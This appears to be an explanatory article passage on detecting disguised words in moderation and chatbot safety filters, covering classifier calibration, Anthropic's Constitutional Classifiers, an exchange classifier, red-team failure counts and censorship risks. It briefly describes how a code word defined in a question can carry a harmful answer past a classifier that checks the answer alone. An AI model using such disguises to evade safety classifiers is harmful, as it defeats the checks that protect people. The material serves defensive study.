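Asking the writer takes little effort when only the writer knows the missing context. A chatbot can ask what the writer means by "corn" before it answers. The reply is weak evidence if the writer has a reason to lie, and the question is pointless for a pun that plainly has both meanings.

The weight given to each kind of error should differ by subject. Missing a threat is worse than missing a swearword, so a possible threat can go to a moderator at a lower p. For self-harm, removal may be the wrong response even when the reading is certain, because someone who writes "unalive" about themselves may need help that deleting the post would not provide. Wróbel and colleagues designed their guard so that a service could respond with sources of support.

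These calculations work only if p is close to the real probability, and a detector's raw score may not be. In an early version of the classifier by Górski and colleagues, texts about self-harm had an average score of 0.81 on familiar data but 0.27 on prompts written in a different style. The classifier still ranked a self-harm text above a text that wasn't about self-harm 94% of the time, but a threshold of 0.5 would have missed many self-harm texts. An operator should compare scores with labelled posts from the same service and repeat the comparison when people's writing changes.

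The probability must also be the chance that a post breaks the rule, not that it contains a forbidden word. Górski and colleagues tested their classifier on posts from the Polish site Wykop. It flagged 85.5% of the posts that moderators had left up, many of which contained swearing and insults. Bielik Guard, trained partly on social media posts, flagged 23.0%. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) offers one remedy. Its written rules list legitimate uses of a subject, such as journalism, legal discussion and support for victims, beside the harmful ones, and its developers generate training examples of both.

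### Judging a chatbot's question and answer together

A chatbot's answer can provide context that the question lacks. If a user asks about "seggs" and the chatbot begins to explain contraception, the filter can use the answer to interpret the question. Likewise, an answer full of harmless words may be harmful if the question has given those words another meaning.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system, in which one classifier checked the user's message and another separately checked the chatbot's answer. Both were trained on artificial examples based on written rules about what to allow and block. The answer classifier did not receive the question, so it could miss a code word that the question had defined. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of an answer about "food flavorings" that looks innocent until it is read with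 the question, which shows that the phrase stands for chemicals.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which assesses the question alone and then reassesses the exchange repeatedly as the chatbot writes its answer, so it can stop an answer partway through. The researchers hired people to try to defeat both systems and counted serious failures, in which the chatbot gave detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

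| System | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |

The rate fell by about half, but two failures are too few for a precise comparison. At the old rate, the testers would have found about four failures in 226,000 attempts, and they would have found two or fewer by chance about one time in five. The exchange classifier also used a larger model to judge answers, which may account for some of the improvement and made the system about 50% more expensive. The study covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and has no separate score for disguised words.

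Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the computation needed by using two stages. A lightweight classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% in one version, to a better classifier. The first stage never refuses anything, so its false alarms only use some extra computation. In the final version, this stage is a probe, a small program that reads the numbers the chatbot already computes while it writes. When run silently on real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. According to Anthropic, the first system refused 0.38% of harmless requests, and the new one adds only about 1% to the cost of running the chatbot.

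A social network could use the same arrangement for disguised words. Sound matching could select posts with possible disguises, and a language model could then classify each one in the context of its thread. Posts that sound matching misses never reach the language model, so sound matching should favour recall.

### State censorship

A program that restores insults can restore political criticism just as easily. C2TU defines toxicity only by its word list, so anyone could replace the insults with politicians' names and use it to find disguised dissent. Michigan Public's *Don't get 'river-crabbed!' How China is cracking down on punny dissent* (2024) describes a blogger who asked how to clean a flask, using a Mandarin word that sounds like Xi Jinping's name. A pinyin table would find that pun as readily as it finds "spicy chicken".

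Ma and colleagues anticipate this use. They intend C2TU only for academic research, require users to ask for permission, and promise to refuse government agencies and companies closely tied to governments. These restrictions may deter people who respect them, but they are unlikely to stop a censor, because the code is online and an engineer could rebuild the method from the paper.

On 11 October 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Education began a campaign against distorted words, invented slang and obscure expressions, with protecting minors as a stated aim, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CAC Clear and Bright Special Campaign*. Radio Free Asia's *China launches crackdown on ‘unauthorized’ use of language* reports that the campaign covers homophones. The commentator 木须虫 quotes the campaign's targets as distortions of sound, shape and meaning, which are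 also the main clues that detectors use. Many users responded by blaming government censors and the big platforms, according to China Digital Times.

Weibo had already made a similar promise in July 2022, when it announced action against homophones and "misspelled" words, according to Language Log's *"Grass Mud Horse" and other homophonic puns threatened with extinction*. The newspaper 海峡都市报 (2023) reports that Weibo, Douyin and Bilibili also said that month that they would improve their models for recognising keywords. None of these reports shows that a platform uses C2TU or any other published detector.

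Some of this moderation may remove real abuse, and concern for children's language is not in itself political. The danger arises when the target is as broad as "obscure expressions" and the authority gives little weight to the harm of wrongful removal. If that harm is set to zero in the calculation above, removal becomes the best choice for every post with any chance of breaking the rule.

### Whether to deploy a detector

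Even a detector with poor precision can save moderators a lot of work. In the pessimistic calculation, reviewing the 2,812 posts GPT-4o flagged would uncover 436 cases of disguised abuse, compared with about 28 from reviewing the same number of posts at random. A context-sensitive detector is also fairer than a longer word list, because it can let through posts that use a word like "corn" literally, such as recipes.

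The objections mainly concern what happens after a detector flags a text. Disguised spelling is sometimes the only way for a sex educator or a reporter to get past a crude filter, and a detector that restores the word and applies the same crude rule would block them again. Mistakes would fall disproportionately on people who write in dialect. A company might also build a detector to find fraud and later have to hand it to a government that would use it to look for different words.

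The case for deploying a detector is therefore strongest for a narrow set of serious harms, on a service where people review the flags and writers can appeal. A service without moderators could still use restored text to rank posts or offer help, but it should not remove a post because of a restored word alone.

An operator should also decide in advance when to switch the detector off. With the costs used above, it should be switched off when fewer than one flag in five is correct, because reviewing the flags then costs more than the abuse they uncover. The operator can track this by checking a fresh sample of flagged posts every month.
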